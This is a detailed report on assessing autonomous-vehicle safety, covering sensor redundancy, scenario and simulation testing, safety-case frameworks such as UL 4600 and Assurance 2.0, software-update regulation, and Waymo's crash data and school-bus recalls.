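Car makers can at least avoid designing in shared causes of failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that merging camera, radar and lidar data gives redundancy without independence, and proposes two subsystems that could each drive the car alone. Werling and colleagues describe BMW's Level 3 system, which uses both merged and separate sensor data. It has a channel that combines all the sensors for a comfortable ride, and it calculates safety limits separately from each sensor. If the car violates two or more of those limits, it switches to a safe fallback path.

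Some shared causes of failure lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the sensors' outputs are combined, and calibration errors that shift an object's position while every sensor still appears healthy. A shared clock, power supply, washer pump or team of annotators could also cause joint failures. An assessor should ask for a list of such causes and a test of each, such as delaying all the sensor data by 200 milliseconds. At 50 km/h the car travels almost 3 metres in that time. Such tests don't prove that the sensors fail independently, but they are more convincing than multiplying failure rates on the assumption that they do.

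### Testing by scenario

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also test the situations in which crashes are likely. They build a catalogue of scenarios from crash reports, recorded traffic and hazard analysis, then vary the details of each one, because repeating an identical simulation adds no information. For a cut-in, for example, they vary the gap, the difference in speed and the rate of sideways movement, using values from the range found in real traffic.

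A pass rate for the whole catalogue means little, because some scenarios happen every hour and others once in a car's lifetime. The developer has to weight each result by how often its scenario occurs, as with the perception budget. The figures here are invented.

| Scenario | Encounters per million km | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in closely | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |
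| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Cargo falls from a truck ahead | 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.12 |

Falling cargo contributes as much risk as hidden pedestrians, although it is 50 times rarer. Its frequency is the hardest to measure, and if it were actually three per million kilometres, the total would rise to 0.22. An assessor should therefore check the sources for the second column as carefully as the test results in the third.

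Developers often report coverage as the share of combinations listed in the catalogue that they have tested, but this figure can reach 100 percent even if the catalogue omits half of what happens on the road.

Developers can still estimate how often a car will meet a type of encounter missing from their data. They sort a large sample of real encounters into types and count the types that appear exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of encounters approximates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type, a rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. With 40 such types among a million encounters, the chance is 40 in a million. A car with ten encounters an hour would meet a new type about every 2,500 hours. If one in 100 of these ended in a severe crash, there would be one severe crash every 250,000 hours, 40 times the earlier target rate of one in 10 million hours.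 The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides encounters into types, and it applies only to the places and seasons in the sample.

Gottschalk and colleagues kept apparently harmless images in their test requirement because fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that a person would not consider dangerous. A catalogue of situations that are difficult for human drivers can miss those that are difficult only for a machine. Developers should therefore add some randomly chosen ordinary driving to every scenario test.

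### Accelerated simulation

A simulator can generate dangerous encounters far more often than they occur in traffic, and importance sampling corrects the estimated crash rate for the difference. Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 is dangerously close in traffic. The tester makes one in ten simulated cut-ins dangerous and gives each crash in a dangerous cut-in a weight of 1/10,000, the ratio of the natural frequency to the artificial one. If the car crashes in 20 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, all of them dangerous, the estimated rate is 20/10,000 × 1/10,000, or two crashes per 10 million cut-ins. To see 20 crashes at the natural frequency, the tester would have to simulate about 100 million cut-ins, 10,000 times as many.

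Real applications have achieved similar gains. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then weighted the results to correct for this. They reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic. They also tested a real automated car on a track among virtual vehicles. The car's cameras and lidar could not detect these vehicles, so the results concern driving decisions much more than perception.

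The speed-up depends on knowing which situations cause failures. Suppose the car in the cut-in example also has a perception fault that makes it crash in one in 100,000 *ordinary* cut-ins. The 9,000 ordinary cut-ins in the simulation would probably include no such crash, and the estimate would be about 50 times too low. The estimate is also only as accurate as the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins in real traffic. If they are three times as common as the tester assumed, they cause three times as many crashes as estimated.

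### When to trust a simulator

More simulation reduces the error due to chance but not the error in the simulator. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, the simulated car detects a pedestrian whom the real car would miss. Even a billion simulated encounters can't show that the real miss rate is below one in 10,000. The UN rules require the manufacturer to demonstrate that its simulator is credible, which for perception mostly means demonstrating that its sensor models are credible.

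The basic way to check a simulator is to recreate a real drive in it. Engineers record a scene with the car's own sensors and measure the positions of everything in it with more accurate instruments. They then build the same scene in the simulator, run the same perception software on the real and simulated data, and compare the results. They should use recordings that nobody used to tune the simulator, just as they would test a neural network on data it wasn't trained on.

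The comparison has to cover individual encounters as well as averages. Suppose the real detector misses 20 pedestrians in 1,000 recorded encounters and also misses 20 in the simulated versions, but only four of the pedestrians are the same. The miss rates match even though the simulator misrepresents which pedestrians are hard to detect. It might make distant people too hard to detect and people in low sun too easy. In that case, a developer who used it to set a speed limit for low sun would set the limit too high.

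The developer should also state the error in a form testers can use. For example, the simulated detector might find pedestrians from 4 metres farther away than the real one on average, and from no more than 10 metres farther away in 95 percent of cases. A car at 50 km/h needs to detect a pedestrian from 23 metres, so a cautious tester would accept a simulated detection only at 33 metres or more. If too many tests fail, the developer has to improve the sensor model or test on a track.

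A simulator also needs its own limits of use. One that has been shown to match recordings only in daylight and in rain up to 5 mm/h is not validated for night or snow. Some simplifications make a simulator unsuitable for whole classes of test. Every pedestrian in SMIRK's simulator had the same radar signature, so no number of runs could have shown how well its radar detects different people.

Developers most need simulation for near-fatal encounters, but these simulations are also the hardest to validate because few real recordings of such encounters exist. Track tests can supply some of the missing data. A developer might simulate 10,000 versions of a child running out from behind a van, then repeat 30 of them on a track with a moving dummy, including those in which the simulated car only just stopped. Close agreement between simulation and track in those cases is stronger evidence that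 the simulation is accurate than agreement in many easy ones.

The faults a simulation can reveal also depend on how much of the real car it includes. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs with simulated hardware, which is cheap and quick. *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) describes hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real components such as sensors and control units exchange signals with the simulation. This can reveal faults that software-in-the-loop testing might miss, such as an overloaded computer delivering its results a tenth of a second late.

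### Combining the evidence

Each kind of testing is best at answering a different question.

| Where | Question it answers best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | How does a sensor's performance change with light, heat or distance? | Whether that performance is enough for the car |
| Test track | Does the real car stop in a known, dangerous situation? | How it behaves in the many situations nobody set up |
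| Public road | How often do situations occur, and which are missing from the catalogue? | How often rare, fatal failures happen |
| Simulation | How does the result change across thousands of variations? | Whether the simulator is right |

To assess how a vehicle handles a pedestrian crossing in low sun, engineers measure in the laboratory how much glare the camera tolerates and build this into the sensor model. They check the model on a test track with a dummy and a real car. Road recordings show how often pedestrians cross in low sun, and simulations vary the pedestrians' speed, clothing and position. The developer can then calculate a crash rate for this scenario and enter it in the catalogue.

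Errors can build up along this chain, so the final figure needs checking. Fatal crashes are too rare to check it against, but hard stops are common. Suppose the simulation predicts 40 hard stops in the next 100,000 miles of road testing. If the simulation is accurate, the actual number will still vary by chance, but it should usually fall between about 28 and 52. If the car makes 70, something in the catalogue, the sensor models or the simulated traffic is wrong, and the developer should find it before using the same simulation to predict deaths.

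A developer could reasonably stop testing and seek approval once such predictions hold in every part of the ODD, new types of encounter have become rare, and several million miles support the claim about injuries. The death rate will still be uncertain. Salako and Muhammad mention one way to handle this, confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small fleet and enlarges it only as safe driving accumulates. If the true death rate were ten times the human average, a fleet would have about a 10 percent chance of being involved in a death in its first million miles. If it drove 100 million miles before anyone reviewed the results, it would be involved in about 11 deaths on average.

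## Writing and judging the safety case

A safety case is a developer's explanation of why thousands of test results from laboratories, tracks, roads and simulators, taken together, show that a car is safe enough. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and the reasoning that connects the two.

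A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the lidar detects a person in dark clothing at 30 metres". The evidence for it might be a report of range tests. The argument explains why those tests are enough, for example because they used the darkest fabric that people commonly wear. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, such as that the lidar's window is clean. The developer divides a broad claim into narrower ones until test results or analyses can support each one directly. Many developers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning and evidence.

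Most arguments in a safety case make their conclusion likely without proving it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if true premises would give enough confidence in its conclusion, and sound if its premises are also true. A sound case can become unsound without anyone editing it, for instance if a supplier changes the coating on the lidar's window and this makes a premise false.

### A fragment about pedestrians

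Suppose a developer makes this claim: "Within its ODD, the car detects a pedestrian in its path in time to stop, and fails to do so at most once in 100 million encounters." The ODD is mapped city roads with a 50 km/h limit, by day and night, in rain of up to 5 mm/h. "In time" means when the pedestrian is at least 23 metres away, the stopping distance calculated earlier. The figures in the table are invented.

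| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The camera and the lidar each receive a usable signal from a pedestrian 30 metres away | Laboratory range tests; track tests in artificial rain | Both sensors are clean and aligned |
| Networks | Each sensor has its own network, which fails to report at most one pedestrian in 10,000 before she is 23 metres away | 30,000 recorded encounters for each network, without a miss | The recordings represent the ODD |
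| Monitor | If either sensor's range falls below 30 metres, the car recognises this within a second and slows down | Tests with covered, wet and dirty sensors | Sensors degrade on the road as they did in the tests |
| Planner | If either network reports a pedestrian, the car starts braking within half a second, at 6 metres per second squared | 10,000 closed-loop simulations; 200 track runs | The road surface allows that braking |

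The argument is that a pedestrian is in danger only if both networks miss her. One in 10,000 multiplied by one in 10,000 is one in 100 million, which is the limit in the main claim.

### Trying to break it

A reviewer looks for ways the main claim could be false even if every test report is accurate, and this fragment has at least three.

The first is a missing condition. The planner's sub-claim assumes the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, but the ODD doesn't specify the road surface. On wet leaves that allow only 4, the car needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, farther than even the sensors' sub-claim covers. The developer could exclude such roads or slow the car to about 42 km/h on them, but would then have to show that the car can recognise them. The main claim also leaves out pedestrians who step out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. They need a separate claim about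 how the planner chooses its speed beside parked vehicles.

The test data don't match the ODD either. Suppose 19 percent of the car's encounters happen at night but only 600 of the 30,000 recordings were made then. By the 3/r rule, 600 encounters without a miss show only that the night-time miss rate is below about one in 200. If the rate were that high, the network would miss almost ten pedestrians in 10,000 overall, nearly ten times what the sub-claim allows.

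Real developers face the same problem with rare cases. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that people crouching or lying on a highway are harder to see and rarer than people standing, and that the company had never observed some of these cases on public roads. Aurora therefore staged them on test tracks, with people lying at various angles to the lane. This is sensible, but a reviewer should ask, as with SMIRK's test images, how many different people, clothes and lighting conditions the recordings include.

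The third fault is the multiplication, because nothing in the evidence column shows that the two networks fail independently. If they miss exactly the same people, the evidence supports a limit of only one miss in 10,000, which is 10,000 times too high. Aurora's report similarly describes its backup steering, braking, power and computing as having "a very small risk of failing at the same time for the same reason". The report is a public summary, so the evidence may be in the full safety case. A reviewer would want to see it there, with a figure for the risk and a list of the shared causes Aurora considered.

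To find such faults, reviewers can check for the five kinds of defect listed in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019): defects in the requirements, the design, the implementation, the verification plan, and the response to bad inputs or broken parts. The missing road surface is a requirements defect, and the shortage of night recordings is a defect in the verification plan. A shared blind spot in the two networks would be a design defect.

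### UL 4600 and the quality of the argument

The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. "We're standardizing the safety case," its lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The first edition had 281 pages, mostly lists of things a developer might forget, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. Each requirement comes with prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended, and a developer can skip those that don't matter for its vehicle. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition, calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

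A test standard, such as the American rule on automatic emergency braking, requires a result that any laboratory can check. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. Under the draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a developer who claims that perception performs acceptably must report at least how often it misses objects and how often it reports ones that aren't there. But the developer decides what rates are acceptable. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 could conform if the developer showed convincingly in the safety case that the rest of the car made up for those misses.

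This flexibility suits a technology with no settled design. However, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the person who writes a safety case under UL 4600 also defines what "safe" means in it. A reviewer could therefore receive a well-organised argument that a vehicle meets a safety target set far too low.

Conformity requires experts on the development team to judge the technical substance, and then an independent assessor to review the case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's main contributors and last updated in 2021, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. An assessor doing this would probably notice the missing road surface in the fragment above, but might well accept the claim of independence, because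 recognising that fault takes some knowledge of statistics and neural networks.

The assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman recommends an outside firm. The developer gets no certificate and doesn't have to publish the case or even announce that it conforms.

### Assurance 2.0 and the treatment of doubt

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes objections part of the safety case. The author records each specific reason for doubt, called a defeater, beside the claim, evidence or reasoning it challenges. In an ordinary safety case, objections may appear only in the reviewer's notes.

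*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI models that might help hackers, says the safety case's author must refute a defeater, fix the problem or openly accept it as a residual doubt. If the author can't remove or reduce a significant doubt, the main claim fails.

In the pedestrian fragment, one defeater would be "both networks miss people in dark clothing at night". The developer could refute it with enough night recordings of such people, or restrict the car to 30 km/h at night, a speed at which it would need to detect a pedestrian from only 10 metres. Accepting the doubt would be hard to justify, because the resulting miss rate could be thousands of times the maximum allowed.

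Safety case authors tend to look for evidence that they are right. To counter this, Assurance 2.0 has them write counter-claims and whole counter-cases, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes. For the fragment, a second team would argue that the car does *not* detect pedestrians in time, and see how well the same evidence supports that claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects doubts, called defeaters, from published cases, which gives that team a starting point. The procedure should help, provided the people looking for defeaters have something to gain by finding them.

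Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. The method has its users set the thresholds for acceptable doubt, so, like UL 4600, it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the end-to-end driving network of Wayve, a British company that employs one of the authors. An end-to-end network can't be divided into a perception claim and a planner claim as the fragment was, so they divided the case by stages of work. They started from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaced it with the more concrete claim that it meets all its requirements. A side claim justifies this step by stating that the requirements are complete and correct.

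The team then identifies 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars in the field. For each stage they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and how each of these has been checked. That produces at least 150 sub-cases before anyone adds doubts, so the team records them in spreadsheets and plans to generate the diagrams automatically.

Chen and colleagues worked out three parts of the case. The part on testing staff uses a CV as evidence that the test manager is suitable, and supports it with a report on the manager's qualifications. Such evidence could have exposed some of the failings at Uber, but it does little to show whether the car will stop for a child. Much of the argument depends on the side claim that the requirements are complete, which nobody can fully establish for driving on open roads.

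### Who decides

The first people to judge a safety case usually work for the company that wrote it. At Waymo, a group from many departments compares each software release with preset targets and makes a recommendation to the company's Safety Board, which gives final approval (Victor, a Waymo researcher, 2021). In June 2025 the company published the twelve criteria that guide this decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approval guidelines behind them.

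At Aurora, a Safety Review Board of senior leaders decides whether to launch. If a requirement passes its test, the company closes the corresponding claim. If it fails, the company must resolve or reduce the risk, unless the board accepts it. Business and legal risks also factor into the release process. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for the list of accepted risks, because it shows where the company found its case weakest.

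These boards have to decide without knowing the death rate. Wagner and Carlan propose an approach they call "positive trust balance", which bases the decision on testing, careful engineering, feedback from the road and a good safety culture. They warn companies against setting low initial targets in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. The approach is reasonable, since the alternative is never to deploy, but it relies partly on a judgement of the company's safety culture, which the company itself is poorly placed to make.

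If the company hires independent assessors, they examine the case next. Under type approval, a technical service also examines it, and the authority decides whether to grant approval. In 2019 Koopman and colleagues proposed that the authority also repeat a random subset of the developer's tests. A developer who doesn't know which results the authority will check has a good reason to report all of them accurately.

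### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Both companies have published a good deal about how they build their safety cases but much less of the contents. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe Waymo's approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which they call "a methods paper, not a results paper". For each test method, Waymo claims that the pass criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. Waymo's template for these claims has columns for limitations and counter-arguments, which resemble the defeaters of Assurance 2.0.

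The paper applies this to Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, in which the car has to do at least as well as a computer model of an attentive driver. The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, and they give weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Other methods have to fill these gaps, and the paper does not show whether Waymo has filled them.

Aurora has published the top four levels of claims in its framework. Its safety report also describes the sensors, the ODD and the company's procedures, but contains few test results.

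| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Method, claim template, twelve readiness criteria | Top four levels of claims, safety report |
| Outside reviewers | TÜV SÜD (2025) | TÜV SÜD (2024), Edge Case (2026) |
| What they examined | How Waymo writes and manages its safety case | Safety management (TÜV SÜD); structure of the whole case and a sample of claims (Edge Case) |

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reviewed Waymo's policy documents and interviewed its staff. Waymo (2025) reported that the safety-case programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and an international standard on their structure. The audit therefore supports the claim that Waymo has a sound process for writing a safety case, but it doesn't establish that the finished case is convincing.

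The American consultancy Edge Case went further with Aurora in a three-month review that it announced in June 2026. It had broad access to Aurora's systems and teams, examined the structure of Aurora's whole safety case, and itself chose which claims to test in detail. It concluded that the case was well structured and that hard facts supported Aurora's claims.

How much this means depends on the sample size, which the announcement doesn't include. If a case has 1,000 claims, ten of them unsupported, a reviewer who picks 100 at random has about a 35 percent chance of finding none of the ten. If the reviewer picks 300, the chance falls to about 3 percent. A reviewer can do better by concentrating on the claims whose failure could kill someone. Neither company's announcement lists any defects the reviewers found, although a review of this size would normally find some.

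An outside review can prevent an unsafe launch only if the company waits for its result before launching. Aurora was already expanding its driverless network when it hired Edge Case in early 2026. Another trucking company, Gatik, promised in October 2024 not to start driverless operation until outside reviewers were satisfied, as Transport Topics reported in *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit*.

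### Objections to the method

Critics such as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, object that the author of a safety case argues for a conclusion already reached and can leave out whatever doesn't fit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes write the case to document decisions they have already made. Favarò and colleagues reply that Waymo includes safety work from the start of development and that publishing its method reduces the temptation to report only good news. The first part of the reply is stronger, because an outsider can't tell from a published method whether the company dropped an unfavourable test. Targets fixed before testing offer better protection, if the reviewer can see the dates and all the results.

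The reviewers' independence is also open to question. Aurora paid for its own review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on the board of the reviewer, Edge Case. Edge Case says that Urmson has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. That may be true, but its staff still know that the client is a board member's company. Edge Case also helped to develop UL 4600 and wrote the Open Autonomy framework. Torc has hired it both to align Torc's safety case with that framework and to assess the result. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have this expertise, but if the framework omits something important, the safety case and the review could both miss it.

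Applicants usually pay for technical services as well, but the authority appoints the service and can withdraw the appointment. Voluntary reviews would improve under a similar arrangement, in which the developer pays a fee and a regulator or an insurer chooses the reviewer.

A further objection is that authorities lack the specialists to judge these cases. Even the short fragment about pedestrians needs someone who understands lidar, someone who can question a training set and someone who can recognise a false assumption of independence. An authority could hire these specialists for each case or share them with other countries. But it would still need an agreed method, and *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) finds that systematic methods for evaluating safety cases remain underdeveloped.

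Finally, the evidence is confidential. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and a full list of a car's weaknesses could help an attacker. These are reasons to keep evidence from the public, but not from the authority. Wagner and Carlan, who work for Edge Case, write that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk". A developer could give the authority everything and publish a summary that includes the main claims, the limits of the ODD and the doubts it has accepted.

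### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Other industries have used safety cases for decades. Lieu (2021), in a presentation for Aurora, lists oil and gas, railways, defence, medical devices and nuclear power. Safety cases can turn out quite differently, as two British examples show.

In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and this became law. The British sector has had no fire or explosion on that scale since. Other reforms, including a new regulator, came in at the same time, so this record can't be attributed to safety cases alone.

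In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the fire, had missed the danger that destroyed it. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and the independent adviser had approved their work without properly checking it.

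A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same assumption. Offshore operators must also consult their workers' elected safety representatives when they prepare a safety case, so some of the people at risk can question it. Pedestrians have no such representatives and for now depend on the authority to ask questions for them.

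## Software updates, monitoring and what deployment has shown

In August 2025 Waymo released driving software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and states that the fault appeared only with that release.

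A certificate issued in July 2025 would have covered software that most of the fleet no longer ran by October. The engineers had changed the prediction software, but the fault appeared in how the car yields. Retraining a network makes such side effects even harder to foresee, because it can change every weight at once.

### Which evidence to produce again

If developers had to repeat all the certification work for every release, even one that retrains only the camera's pedestrian detector, most updates would never be released, including those that fix dangerous faults.

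| Existing evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Laboratory range tests of the sensors | Still valid if hardware and firmware are unchanged |
| Road data on how often each situation occurs | Still valid |
| Miss rates by distance, light and weather | Measure again in full |
| Overlap between the camera's misses and the lidar's | Measure again |
| Checks of the simulator against real recordings | Repeat with the new network |
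| Closed-loop tests of the whole system | Repeat, because the planner now receives different errors |
| Audit of the company's processes | Still valid if the company followed them for this update |

Regression testing repeats old tests to find out whether a change broke something. The developer needs to compare the results case by case, because an update can reduce the total number of misses and still add new ones. Suppose the old detector missed 20 pedestrians in 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 15. The new detector may have fixed 13 of the old misses and added eight of its own. If all eight are children at dusk, the developer shouldn't release the update.

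A developer can also release the update to a small part of its fleet first. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so 5 percent of it covers about 200,000. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 miles has an 86 percent chance of appearing within a week, while one that occurs once in a million miles has an 18 percent chance. Someone also has to notice the fault, which is harder when it doesn't cause a collision.

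### An update under UN Regulation No. 156

In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 156 governs how a manufacturer changes the software of an approved vehicle. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the process by which it assesses, tests, delivers and records updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, according to Intecs Solutions (2021). The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* identifies ISO 24089 as the closest technical standard.

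The manufacturer first classifies each update by identifying the systems it may affect and checking which of them have type approval. New colours on the passenger's screen affect no type-approved system, but a retrained pedestrian detector affects the ADS.

Under *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, the manufacturer then assesses whether the update makes entries in the approval file out of date, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. It is hard to decide whether old test results cover a retrained neural network. Every retraining would go to the authority if new weights were enough to invalidate earlier tests, but none would if a network with the same inputs, outputs and ODD counted as the same system. A sensible manufacturer would agree limits with the authority in advance,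 for example that a retrained detector needs fresh approval if its miss rate rises for any group of pedestrians or in any kind of weather.

The manufacturer then runs its regression tests. It must record what the update is for, which approved systems it affects, and that it passed verification and validation. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the tests, so an assessor has to judge from the safety case whether they were enough. Waymo's August 2025 release could have met the record-keeping requirement and still had the school-bus fault.

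If a software update affects a vehicle's type approval, the manufacturer applies to the approval authority for an extension or a new approval, as Zastrow (2021) of the car maker Stellantis explains. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the software in a car to its type approval, so an inspector can check whether the car is running an approved version. Under the amended regulation, each system approval assessed during an update of registered vehicles needs an RXSWIN unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system, according to a document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

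Updating cars already on the road raises a further legal problem. Type-approval law covers the vehicle type, but once a car is sold it falls under national registration law. In 2021 Zastrow asked governments to harmonise their rules for updating registered cars. This matters a good deal for robotaxis, which may receive dozens of updates in their working lives.

The United States has no equivalent step, so Waymo could deploy its August 2025 release without federal approval.

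### What companies report from the road

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after sale. In the United States, the main source of data is the crash reports required by a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021. Companies must report crashes involving an ADS or certain Level 2 systems. Before the order, NHTSA often learned of such crashes from the press or the police.

A shorter version of the order took effect in June 2025. From then until the end of the year, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls, counts that don't separate ADS from Level 2 systems. NHTSA has requested a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the reports and is drafting a rule to make the requirement permanent.

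The figure of 517 can't be turned into a crash rate, because companies don't have to report how far they drive. It also includes crashes that did minor damage and crashes that other drivers caused.

A more basic weakness of crash reports as an early warning is that the order doesn't require one when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's school-bus investigation followed a video from Atlanta. Zoox's exemption requires monthly reports of traffic citations and lane departures, which should reveal more faults before they injure someone.

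To use a field report in the safety case, the developer must connect it to a claim. The school-bus incidents contradicted a claim such as "the car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its stop arm". The developer should then restrict the car's operation if necessary, correct the software, add the incident to the regression tests and find out why the earlier tests missed it.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first school bus incident on 22 September 2025. Engineers identified the cause in October, a safety committee approved a correction on 30 October, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The company's chronology lists no restriction on driving near school buses during the 44 days before the first car was corrected. By contrast, when a car entered a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. Neither recall report explains why testing had missed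 the fault.

### Waymo's crash rate against human drivers

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, deployed an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

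*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, using data from 2021 to 2024. The latest totals, reported by EVwire, come from Waymo itself.

| Data | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
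| Waymo's researchers | 56.7 million | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would normally report to police | 68% | Roughly 59–75% |
| Waymo's totals to March 2026 | More than 220 million | Crashes with serious injury or worse | 94% | Roughly 82–99% |

The two rough intervals come from treating Waymo's crashes as random counts and ignoring any uncertainty in the human rate. IIHS counted 64 driverless crashes, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. Waymo's figure of 45 fewer serious crashes implies that its vehicles had about three where human drivers would have had 48.

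The main dispute is over which crashes to count. Human drivers don't report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, while Waymo has strong reasons to report everything the order covers. IIHS therefore read the companies' reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. It kept 22 percent of the 736 crashes it considered. If it had counted twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, its estimated reduction in crashes would have fallen from 68 percent to 36 percent. Injury crashes depend somewhat less on judgement, and IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in those.

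Results also differ by city. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain San Francisco's figure.

Streetsblog USA also considers the average human driver far too low a standard, and neither comparison tests Waymo against the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Both comparisons still show a large benefit over the drivers Waymo's cars replace, and for injury crashes the benefit is too large to be due to chance.

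These figures apply only to the roads and software in the data. IIHS's data end before Waymo offered the public driverless rides on freeways and before the school-bus fault existed. Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. The earlier calculation showed that one would take 272 million miles on unchanged software, even with no deaths.

### School buses

Most of Waymo's recalls concern situations that rarely appear in crash data. For example, a driver who passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so a scenario catalogue built from crash reports would give that manoeuvre almost no weight.

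Waymo attributed the autumn 2025 incidents to a failure in prediction and decision-making, and reported that the sensors used to detect pedestrians and avoid collisions worked throughout. A closed-loop simulation with a stationary bus could have revealed the fault, but only if it continued after the car stopped, because a test that ended at that point would have counted as a success.

The correction didn't end the problem. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district told NHTSA that five of at least 19 violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter announcing software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet.

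An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

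The sensors evidently captured the bus, but the perception software did not identify its signals with certainty, and the decision to continue followed a human mistake. Testers could have looked for this weakness by deliberately giving the car wrong answers and seeing whether it checked them against its own camera images. A safety case that relies on remote assistants also needs their error rate. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

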